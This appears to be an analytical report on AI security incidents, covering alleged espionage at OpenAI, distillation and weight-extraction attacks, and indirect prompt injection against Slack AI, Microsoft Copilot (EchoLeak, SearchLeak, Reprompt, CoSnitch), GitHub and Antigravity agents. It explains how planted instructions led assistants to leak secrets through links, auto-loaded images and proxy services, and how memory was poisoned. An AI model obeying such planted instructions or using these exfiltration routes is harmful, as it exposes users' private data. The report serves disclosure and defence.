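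Prosecutors said on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They wrote that he had sorted the files by date and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox, and that many of the recorded conversations concerned "what may be trade secrets". If the recordings cover the whole of September, most of them can't have come from a device installed on the 28th. Prosecutors had already said that his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

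Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer argued that Alfozan has no covert ties to the Saudi government and had let investigators examine his phone. In a motion for release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. But the lawyer filed the motion the week before prosecutors described the recordings, and prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete.

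On 24 November, a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on 3 December that he was free and that prosecutors would argue for his return to custody that afternoon.

Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, the loss would be recorded conversations and a photograph of what appears to be a confidential business document. It would not include model weights, which are billions of numbers that a microphone can't capture. Executives might well discuss a training method or an unreleased model in such a room, though, and a rival could profit from hearing it.

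### Break-ins and loose internal access

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI confirmed the intrusion but said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limit is less reassuring if employees discussed a frontier model's design in those channels. Reuters did not link the hacker to any government.

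Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. The title was a warning about what could happen, and the memo is not evidence that Chinese spies were behind the intrusion.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company shared information widely internally. It kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It stored research documents on GitHub and Slack. Three of them said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes (closed-off test environments) in which researchers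 stress-tested new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems.

Some staff had taken such concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Afterward, they thought that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, publicly made the same complaint about the whole industry, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

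OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. These statements don't flatly contradict the five people, who were speaking mostly about research and code, and partly about the past. The claim that the weights are stored elsewhere matters most for weight security, but OpenAI did not say how many employees can access them, and outsiders can't check.

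A break-in from July 2026 gives some independent support to the complaints. Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, used an Anthropic model to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. Reuters did not report whether OpenAI had agreed to the test beforehand, so it is unclear whether the case counts as demonstrated or exploited. Either way, outsiders should not have been able to get that far, although OpenAI says the repository would not have given them the weights. The repository's size and complexity may once have helped protect it, because an intruder had to find the valuable parts, but AI agents can now search that much material.

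In late October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed a smaller loss, saying the data included a set of basic account records and some business contact information for customers and partners. Cathedral is the only source for the claim about the staff discussions.

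The broadest claim about spies comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026. Coxon said on a podcast that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, and told the host he was "90% sure". NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the figure without any person, incident or document to support it. Coxon said he was concerned because AI companies recruit quickly from all over the world and vet new employees much less than defence contractors do. Weak vetting makes infiltration easier but doesn't show that it has happened.

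Coxon's experience at both companies makes his opinion worth more than an outsider's, but a researcher would not normally see the results of counter-intelligence investigations. Even if a company did employ a spy, that would not show that the spy had stolen a model. Coxon warned that insiders could take models at any time, not that they had done so.

### How distillation works without the weights

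A company can copy a good deal of a rival's capabilities through the rival's product, without placing anyone inside its offices. In distillation, the company trains its own model, called the student, on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The stronger model is called the teacher.

Suppose the teacher answers a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*ₙ. The distiller adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

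−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. The quantity is large when the student considers the teacher's words unlikely. Averaged over many answers, it is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Only the teacher's text enters the formula, not its weights, so the student can have a different architecture and a much smaller size.

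Collecting a model's answers can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, while RAND's figure for training GPT-4 was $78 million. The $20,000 excludes much of the distiller's cost, since the distiller must also pay for chips and start with a fairly capable student model. The student also learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover, and may imitate the style of an answer without acquiring the skill behind it.

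A model's reasoning is more useful to a distiller than its answers alone. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they reply. The reply to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to find it, but the reasoning shows every step. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to hide the full reasoning from customers, and distillers have a reason to try to recover it.

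Distillation is hard to stop because a distiller's request can look exactly like a paying customer's. A developer has to infer the purpose from patterns across many accounts, such as how many requests they send, when they send them and what they ask, and then work out who controls the accounts.

### The accusations against Chinese firms

American officials and developers made increasingly specific accusations during 2026. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had evidence that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had improperly accessed American models to build its latest one, Kimi K3. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that do this. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused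 a range of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of this kind of distillation, which violates the developers' terms of service.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they accused six China-based firms of using distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. These models belong to four competing American developers, so the warning goes beyond one company's complaint about a rival, though it is still an accusation rather than a court finding.

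OpenAI gave a more detailed account of one campaign. Asianet Newsable reports that it began on 1 July, ran at low volume at first and surged later that month. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, they made it visible by manipulating their own exchanges with the models, without breaking its encryption, getting into a database or reading other users' stored conversations. OpenAI said it had disrupted the campaign and shared its findings with the government and with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

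OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it could not determine whether all the operators belonged to one group. This is a weaker claim than saying Moonshot ordered the campaign, and it does not establish that Kimi K3 got its abilities from the extracted text. OpenAI can see the accounts and the traffic, so its description of what happened on its own servers deserves some trust. Its attribution is harder to assess because outsiders cannot see those records and Moonshot competes with OpenAI.

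There is some outside evidence that hidden reasoning could leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another. Xint, which reported the flaw, said it could make it cheaper to build a competing model through distillation. The research shows that the reasoning was not fully sealed off, but it does not show who exploited the weakness.

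Shepard and Eastland reported in July that the Chinese government denied any unfair use of distillation by Chinese developers and threatened reprisals if Washington penalised them. The denial came before the joint warning and did not address the details of OpenAI's account. The word "unfair" also leaves room for distillation that Beijing considers legitimate. Developers everywhere distil their own models to make smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms.

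In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further than the developers had, finding that much of the People's Republic of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Supporting that finding requires proof of extraction and an estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been without it. The developers' traffic records can't provide that estimate. In the same finding, the committee added that American firms help provide the data used to train Chinese models, so it did not attribute all of the progress to covert copying. The report's classified annex may contain evidence that the public can't assess.

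### Recovering part of a model from its answers

A model's answers can also reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in usage fees.

The attack relied on the shape of that layer. Just before choosing a token, a language model computes a list of *d* numbers that summarise the text so far. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix, **W**, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. For Babbage, *d* is 2,048 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so **W** contains roughly 100 million numbers. Because the 50,000 scores are all computed from 2,048 numbers, they can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, whatever the question.

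The researchers collected complete sets of scores for more than *d* different prompts and stacked them in a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, counts the independent directions in the table. The count stops growing at *d*, which reveals a dimension OpenAI had kept secret. The same calculation also recovers **W**, but in coordinates that differ from the original ones by an unknown *d*-by-*d* transformation.

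OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct the full set of scores by raising the scores of a few tokens at a time until those tokens appeared among the most likely, then correcting for the increase.

The researchers also found the value of *d* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model. They estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000, but did not do so. OpenAI had approved the recovery of the smaller models' layers and helped confirm the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

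The recovered layer was not enough to run even Babbage, but the result showed that an attacker can extract part of a model's weights without access to the file. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. They could do so with little disruption to customers, because the attack relied on detailed information about token scores that most customers don't need. Distillation is harder to prevent because it uses the answers that customers pay for.

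## How workplace assistants were made to leak data

An attacker who targets a workplace assistant usually wants the customer's messages and files, not the model. The best-documented examples are Slack AI (2024) and Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025). In both cases, indirect prompt injection made the assistant leak private text as part of a web address.

### Slack AI

Slack AI answers employees' questions from the messages in their company's Slack workspace. It searches the private channels the employee belongs to and all public channels, including those the employee has never joined. A colleague can therefore post text that the assistant may use in its answer, even if the employee has never seen it.

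PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a developer who has saved an API key, a kind of password that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and posts an instruction there. The attacker is the channel's only member, and other people see it only if they search for it, so it can easily go unnoticed in a large company.

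Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both the private note and the attacker's post, and the model receives them together. The model follows the instruction in the post and replies with a link whose address contains the key. When the developer clicks the link, the browser sends that address to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads the key in the log.

The attacker never gets into the private channel and does not need to know what is in it. PromptArmor used an API key as its example, but the same method could leak other private text.

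Slack AI should have cited every message that contributed to the answer, but it cited only the developer's own note. In a second test, PromptArmor made the assistant show a phishing link to a user who had asked for a summary of a manager's messages. That time the citation pointed to the attacker's post. PromptArmor thought the citations were partly random, so employees could not count on them to reveal an attack.

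PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024, the day Slack AI began to use uploaded files as well as messages. It had already finished its tests, which demonstrated the attack only through messages, but it thought it highly likely that a file could carry instructions too. The attacker might then not need an account, because an employee could download a PDF containing the instructions and upload it to Slack.

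Slack asked for more information twice, and on 19 August it replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which every member of a workspace can read, and called this "intended behavior". The reply did not address PromptArmor's complaint that a public message could make the assistant reveal a private one.

The next day, before Slack had fixed anything, PromptArmor published its findings so that customers could change their settings. Slack announced a patch on 21 August. According to SC Media, a security news site, Slack did not confirm that the patch addressed PromptArmor's finding, although Slack's advisory mentioned a researcher's blog post from 20 August. Salesforce, which owns Slack, said the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised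 access to customer data.

Salesforce was right that the attack had limits. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, and the victim had to ask a suitable question and then click. But companies use private channels to keep information from other employees, so those channels should withstand an attack by a colleague. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, wrote that Slack's first reply showed it did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. He was less worried about API keys than about the many ways attackers could plant malicious instructions and the many kinds of private information they could extract.

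PromptArmor was more charitable and attributed the misunderstanding to how new prompt injection was. The company sells a service that monitors the AI risks of software suppliers, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But Slack issued a patch two days after rejecting the report, so it evidently found something worth fixing. The evidence grade is *demonstrated*.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can send one of them an email. Ravia (2025) explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an attacker therefore needed no account. Itay Ravia heads the research group that found the flaw. The group was then called Aim Labs and belonged to the company Aim Security.

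The attack starts with an email that contains instructions. The employee does not have to open it. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the theft begins when the employee asks Copilot about a subject that the email mentions, such as parental leave or onboarding new staff. Aim Labs made a match more likely by covering several common subjects in a single email.

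Copilot then retrieves the email and places it in the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. The context also holds the earlier conversation and any internal documents the search has found. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive item it can find in the context and writes it into a web address. It presents the address as the location of a picture, which the browser tries to load as soon as the answer appears.

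Copilot's web page let the browser load pictures only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. One approved service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch content from other sites on the browser's behalf. The browser contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server and passed on the address containing the secret.

Aim Labs reached this result through three versions of the attack, each requiring less of the employee. The first produced a link that the employee had to click. The second used a picture, but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to a site the attacker controlled. In the third, the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

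Microsoft had placed four safeguards along this path. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from answers, the list of approved sites limited where pictures could load from, and citations told users where an answer came from. Aim Labs got past all four. Its attack could take anything in the model's context, but not the rest of the mailbox, so how much could leak depended on what Copilot had retrieved for that conversation.

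Ravia called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argued that a specific name could lead to specific defences, just as naming one kind of memory error the "stack overflow" had helped security engineers develop protection against it.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary with the same title as Ravia's report, Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, all of which worked because a model cannot take into account where its tokens came from.

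Willison is right about the mechanism, since Slack AI failed in the same way ten months earlier. Aim Security also had a commercial interest in the new category because it sold a product to guard against it. In practice, the new attack differed by removing one of the Slack attack's limits, the need for the victim to click something.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, gives the order of events. Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft began repairs in April and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published its advisory and Aim Labs published its findings. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) confirms that Aim Security withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt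 with the problem.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in its CVE entry, as reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The score is calculated with CVSS, a standard formula that accounts for how easily an attacker could use a weakness and how much damage could follow.

Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral say only that there was no evidence of such exploitation. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but none of these accounts explains how Microsoft checked. EchoLeak is also graded *demonstrated*.

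Reddy and Gujral's paper is more useful for its timeline than for its assessment of defences. The two researchers used only public information and did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments. One table shows which defences would have stopped which steps. The paper calls this table theoretical in one place and refers to "our tests" in another, but without experiments it can only be an informed judgement. The paper also claims that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, which overlooks earlier working demonstrations on Slack AI and other products.

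### Willison's three conditions

Five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI application. The application can read private data, takes in content an attacker could have written, and can send information to the outside world.

If an application gives a model data worth stealing and a way to send it out, an attacker only needs to plant an instruction, which the model may follow. Willison does not claim the attack works every time, since the same model can respond differently to the same text. But he considers a filter that stops 95% of attempts a failure by the standards of web security.

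| Condition | Slack AI | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Messages in the victim's private channels | Emails, files and chats that Copilot retrieves for the victim, and the conversation so far |
| Untrusted content | A post by anyone with an account in the workspace | An email from anyone |
| A way out | A link that the victim clicks | A picture that the browser loads automatically |
| Evidence grade | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |

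Both assistants met all three conditions, but the last two were more dangerous in EchoLeak. The Slack attacker had to be a member of the workspace and needed the victim to click a link. A stranger could use EchoLeak, and the victim only had to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft also accepted the report more quickly than Slack did, and publicity followed, but the attacker's easier access and the smaller role of the victim are better reasons to consider EchoLeak the more serious flaw.

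Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. An assistant that cannot read private data cannot leak it, but is of little use at work. One that refused all outside content would be almost as limited, because employees want help with emails from customers and suppliers. Vendors have therefore tended to work on the third condition, the ability to send data out. Willison lists 14 earlier flaws of this type, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by.

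Such a fix leaves the model as likely as before to follow a planted instruction. It protects customers only if the vendor has found every route by which data can leave the application, and there are many besides links and images.

Two products from other vendors show how different those routes can be. GitHub offers a connector that lets an AI agent work with a user's software projects. As Willison explains, the agent can read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone may file) and open the user's private projects. Researchers showed that a planted issue could make the agent copy private information into a pull request, where the attacker could read it. The agent leaked the information through an ordinary GitHub function, without using a link or picture. The grade is *demonstrated*.

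The other product is Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which an agent can write code and use a web browser. Willison describes a demonstration by PromptArmor in which a web page disguised as a technical guide contained hidden instructions. The agent read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them to a malicious site by visiting it in its browser. This case is also *demonstrated*. A list of approved image sources would not have prevented the leak, because the agent visited the site itself.

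A vendor can at least check how data might leave its own product. Willison is more concerned about users who connect tools from several vendors, because tools that are each safe alone may together meet all three conditions. No single vendor can then fix the problem.

### Later flaws in Copilot

It was unclear whether Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak stopped this kind of attack in general or only one version of it. Three flaws that the data-security company Varonis disclosed in 2026 help to show which. Researchers would have needed a substantially different method if Microsoft had removed the underlying weakness, but they could be expected to reuse parts of the old attacks if it had repaired only one version.

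Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. The link contains a request written by the attacker, and Copilot carries it out as if the victim had typed it. Copilot then sends personal information to the attacker's server as part of a web address, and the server replies with the next instruction. The exchange can continue after the victim has closed the page, and the original link does not show the later instructions.

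Reprompt is an unusual form of indirect prompt injection. Its first instruction reaches the model where the user's own request would go, so labelling emails and documents as untrusted would not stop it. Only the later instructions arrive as outside content. Reprompt still counts as an application case because a conventional program in the model's place could not have carried out the attacker's requests.

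Varonis reported the Reprompt attack to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) covered the newly disclosed attack on 14 January. Varonis said at the time that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack's grade is *demonstrated*.

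Five months later, Varonis disclosed a similar attack on the business product. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the victim again clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot's search page treats the text in the link as instructions. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox, picks out the requested item and puts it into the address of a picture. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such pictures harmless, but it took effect only after the browser had sent a request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then requested the picture from the attacker's server, using the address that contained the item.

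In the demonstration, Taler took the subject line of an email, which can be valuable if it contains a one-time login code. The same method could reach calendars and company files, because Copilot searches with the employee's permissions. Security tools that judge a link by its website would probably have allowed this one, since it led to a Microsoft site. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026), Microsoft's own record of SearchLeak, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, so the grade is *demonstrated*.

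SearchLeak got in the same way as Reprompt and sent data out the same way as EchoLeak. Varonis was surprised that the link still worked as a way in, because the business version was supposed to have extra protection. The way out was hardly new either, since Ravia's 2025 list of approved image sources already included Bing as well as Teams. Microsoft has apparently closed the route through Teams, but a year later another approved service would still fetch an address chosen by an attacker.

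This is strong but incomplete evidence that the EchoLeak repair was narrow. Microsoft has not described its changes in detail, and the Bing feature may not have been usable in the same way in 2025. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content. That would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's instructions came in a link that the victim opened, not in an email that Copilot retrieved.

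The third flaw, CoSnitch, gives clearer evidence about the Reprompt repair. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the flaw affected Copilot Personal and also began with a link that made Copilot run an attacker's request. The researchers learned of a crucial undocumented setting by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. They could then reach email, files and calendars in services the user had connected to Copilot, including Gmail and Google Drive.

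Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt, but Microsoft did not fix CoSnitch until 18 August 2026. The same product stayed open to the same kind of entry for seven months after the Reprompt patch, so that patch cannot have removed the class of flaw. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited CoSnitch, which is graded *demonstrated*.

CoSnitch also included an attack that Willison's conditions do not cover. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a prepared web page, the page could add an instruction to the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations. In one test, the researchers planted the false claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. This attack can do damage without any private data leaving the application, so blocking every way out would not prevent it. Changing passwords did not remove the instruction, which stayed until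 somebody deleted it from the memory settings.

EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over a year, not six months as The Next Web reported. The Next Web also said that each attack had bypassed the previous fix, but Reprompt could not have bypassed EchoLeak's fix because it affected a different product. Neither Varonis nor Microsoft reports that a complete attack worked again after its patch. The patches seem to have stopped the specific attacks that researchers had reported but left attackers able to combine similar parts in other ways.

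Microsoft has published other Copilot advisories that may concern related flaws. One, issued on 7 May 2026, has the same title as its SearchLeak record. Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces another, from 22 May, whose description matches SearchLeak's word for word but is too general to show how either attack worked. The number of advisories does not prove that Copilot was becoming less secure, because Microsoft now publishes entries for cloud flaws it has already fixed, which outsiders might otherwise never have heard of.

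### How the companies handled the reports

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Made public | What the victim had to do | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | 21 August 2024, if the patch was for this flaw | 20 August 2024 | Ask a question and click a link | Demonstrated |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Ask a question | Demonstrated |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Click a link | Demonstrated |
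| SearchLeak | Date not published | By 4 June 2026 | June 2026 | Click a link | Demonstrated |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | August 2026 | Click a link, or have a web page summarised | Demonstrated |

Slack's fix took a week and Microsoft's took between four and eight months, but the difference does not show that Slack handled its report better. Slack had rejected the report and acted only after PromptArmor had publicly explained the attack. Aim Labs and Varonis kept their findings private while Microsoft prepared its fixes, so they did not give criminals a ready-made method.

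Waiting leaves customers unaware of the danger. Ravia believed that no setting available to an administrator could have prevented EchoLeak, so an early warning might have left companies with little choice except to stop using Copilot, though some might still have wanted that choice. A long delay also gives other people time to find the same flaw. Microsoft credits CoSnitch to three people in separate entries, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. This suggests more than one party found it independently, and a criminal might have found it too.

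The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws mattered most. SearchLeak and CoSnitch both required a click, and Microsoft rated both "critical" on its own scale. But SearchLeak, which exposed companies' internal files, had a CVSS score of 6.5, while CoSnitch had 8.8. SearchLeak scored lower because Microsoft counted only a loss of confidentiality for it, whereas for CoSnitch it also counted a high risk that an attacker could alter data or make it unavailable.

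Public databases can also make a demonstration look like a theft. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm" through unauthorised exfiltration. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD says the monitor does not represent its official views. Microsoft's own record lists no exploitation, and Varonis described only an attack its own researchers had carried out.

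## Attacks on AI applications and agents that reached real victims

Attackers have reached real victims through AI products, but mostly by stealing credentials or tampering with software, not by fooling a model. The clearest exception is Cline, a coding assistant. In January 2026 someone planted an instruction in a bug report that an AI agent would read, and about three weeks later an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline. Nobody has shown that the flaws in Slack AI or Microsoft's Copilot products harmed a customer.

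| Case | Way in | What the attacker took or changed | Known reach | Did the attack depend on a model? | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A GitHub token with too many permissions | Code in one release, which failed to run | Users who installed version 1.84.0 | Not to get in | Exploited against Amazon, a near miss for users |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account, then stored access tokens | Customer records, login credentials and some email | 22 companies confirmed, more than 700 possible | No | Loss confirmed |
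| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | A counterfeit email tool | Copies of outgoing email | About 1,600 downloads, an unknown number in use | No | Exploited |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | An instruction planted in a bug report | A publishing credential, then an unauthorised release | About 4,000 downloads | Yes, to get in | Loss confirmed for the credential |

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, says its products have more than 5,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers could connect Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own clients. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection, which is a string of characters that gives one program access to another without a password. Anyone who copies the token gets the same access.

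The Hacker News (2025), citing Salesloft's advisory, reported that the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into the Drift chatbot's cloud servers and took the tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the campaign, which its security researchers investigated. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, and Google thinks finding these was their main purpose. On 9 August they also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that had been connected to Drift.

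Customers learned of the theft in stages. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, and Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products because of a "security issue". Krebs on Security points out that this notice did not mention stolen tokens. Google published its warning on 26 August, and two days later it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, not only those for Salesforce.

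Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were victims. The true number is probably between the two, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have come forward.

The Drift token theft is the best-documented loss in the table and has the most known victims, but it does not count as an application case. The tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers if Salesloft had replaced Drift's model with a fixed list of answers. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That is a fair description of the chatbot, but less so of the servers behind it, where the attackers found the tokens. The same theft could have happened to any product that stores its customers' access tokens, although press descriptions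 of Drift as an "AI chat agent" make it look like an attack on AI.

### Tampered tools

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers add to their code editor as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider obtained a GitHub token that Amazon used to build the extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, describes the token as "inappropriately scoped", meaning it granted more access than necessary. The outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

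According to the vulnerability entry reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was supposed to run when a programmer opened the extension and then call Amazon Q's command-line tool. The call failed because the code contained a syntax error. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing on customers' systems. Outsiders could check this explanation because every installed copy of that version still contained the faulty code.

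Amazon did not volunteer news of the incident. BeyondMachines, a security news service, reports that the attacker contacted the news outlet 404 Media to expose what the attacker called Amazon's "AI security theater", and that Amazon first acknowledged the incident in its bulletin of 23 July. That motive might explain why the attacker sought publicity, but it does not show that the attacker designed the code to be harmless.

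In the Amazon Q attack, Amazon shipped the attacker's code to its own customers. They escaped harm only because the attacker made a mistake, and no defence stopped the attack. The attacker planned to use the AI tool only after getting in by ordinary means, and never reached that step. The incident is therefore not an example of prompt injection harming a user.

The postmark-mcp package was a counterfeit that let agents send email through Postmark, a mail-delivery service. It was an MCP server, a program that offers agents a tool through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for finding and using outside tools. Postmark states that it had nothing to do with the package, whose author released 15 harmless versions to build trust and then added a line that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue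 Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version to 17 September 2025.

Koi, the security company that discovered the package, put its downloads at 1,500 a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, and from that estimated about 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. These figures are uncertain, partly because ThaiCERT counted only a little over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, the public library that distributed it. Some organisations may also have downloaded it more than once, and some copies may have been earlier, harmless versions. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim, so the case is graded *exploited*.

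The episode was a supply-chain attack, in which a victim installs software that somebody has already corrupted. By Koi's own account, the extra recipient was not visible to the model, because the tool added the address after the model had called it to send the message. Even a model with perfect judgement would have leaked the same emails, and so would an ordinary script that used the package. Koi nevertheless presents the episode as proof that AI assistants obey their tools without question. It sells a product that screens such packages, which may explain its emphasis on the novelty of the target.

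A supply-chain attack on popular software can spread very quickly. Users downloaded corrupted versions of LiteLLM about 47,000 times in the three hours before they were withdrawn, according to *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper proposing a security system for agents. LiteLLM is a library that developers use to connect their programs to different companies' models. The paper takes the figure from another company's article and does not report what the attackers obtained, so the download count does not show how much harm the attack did.

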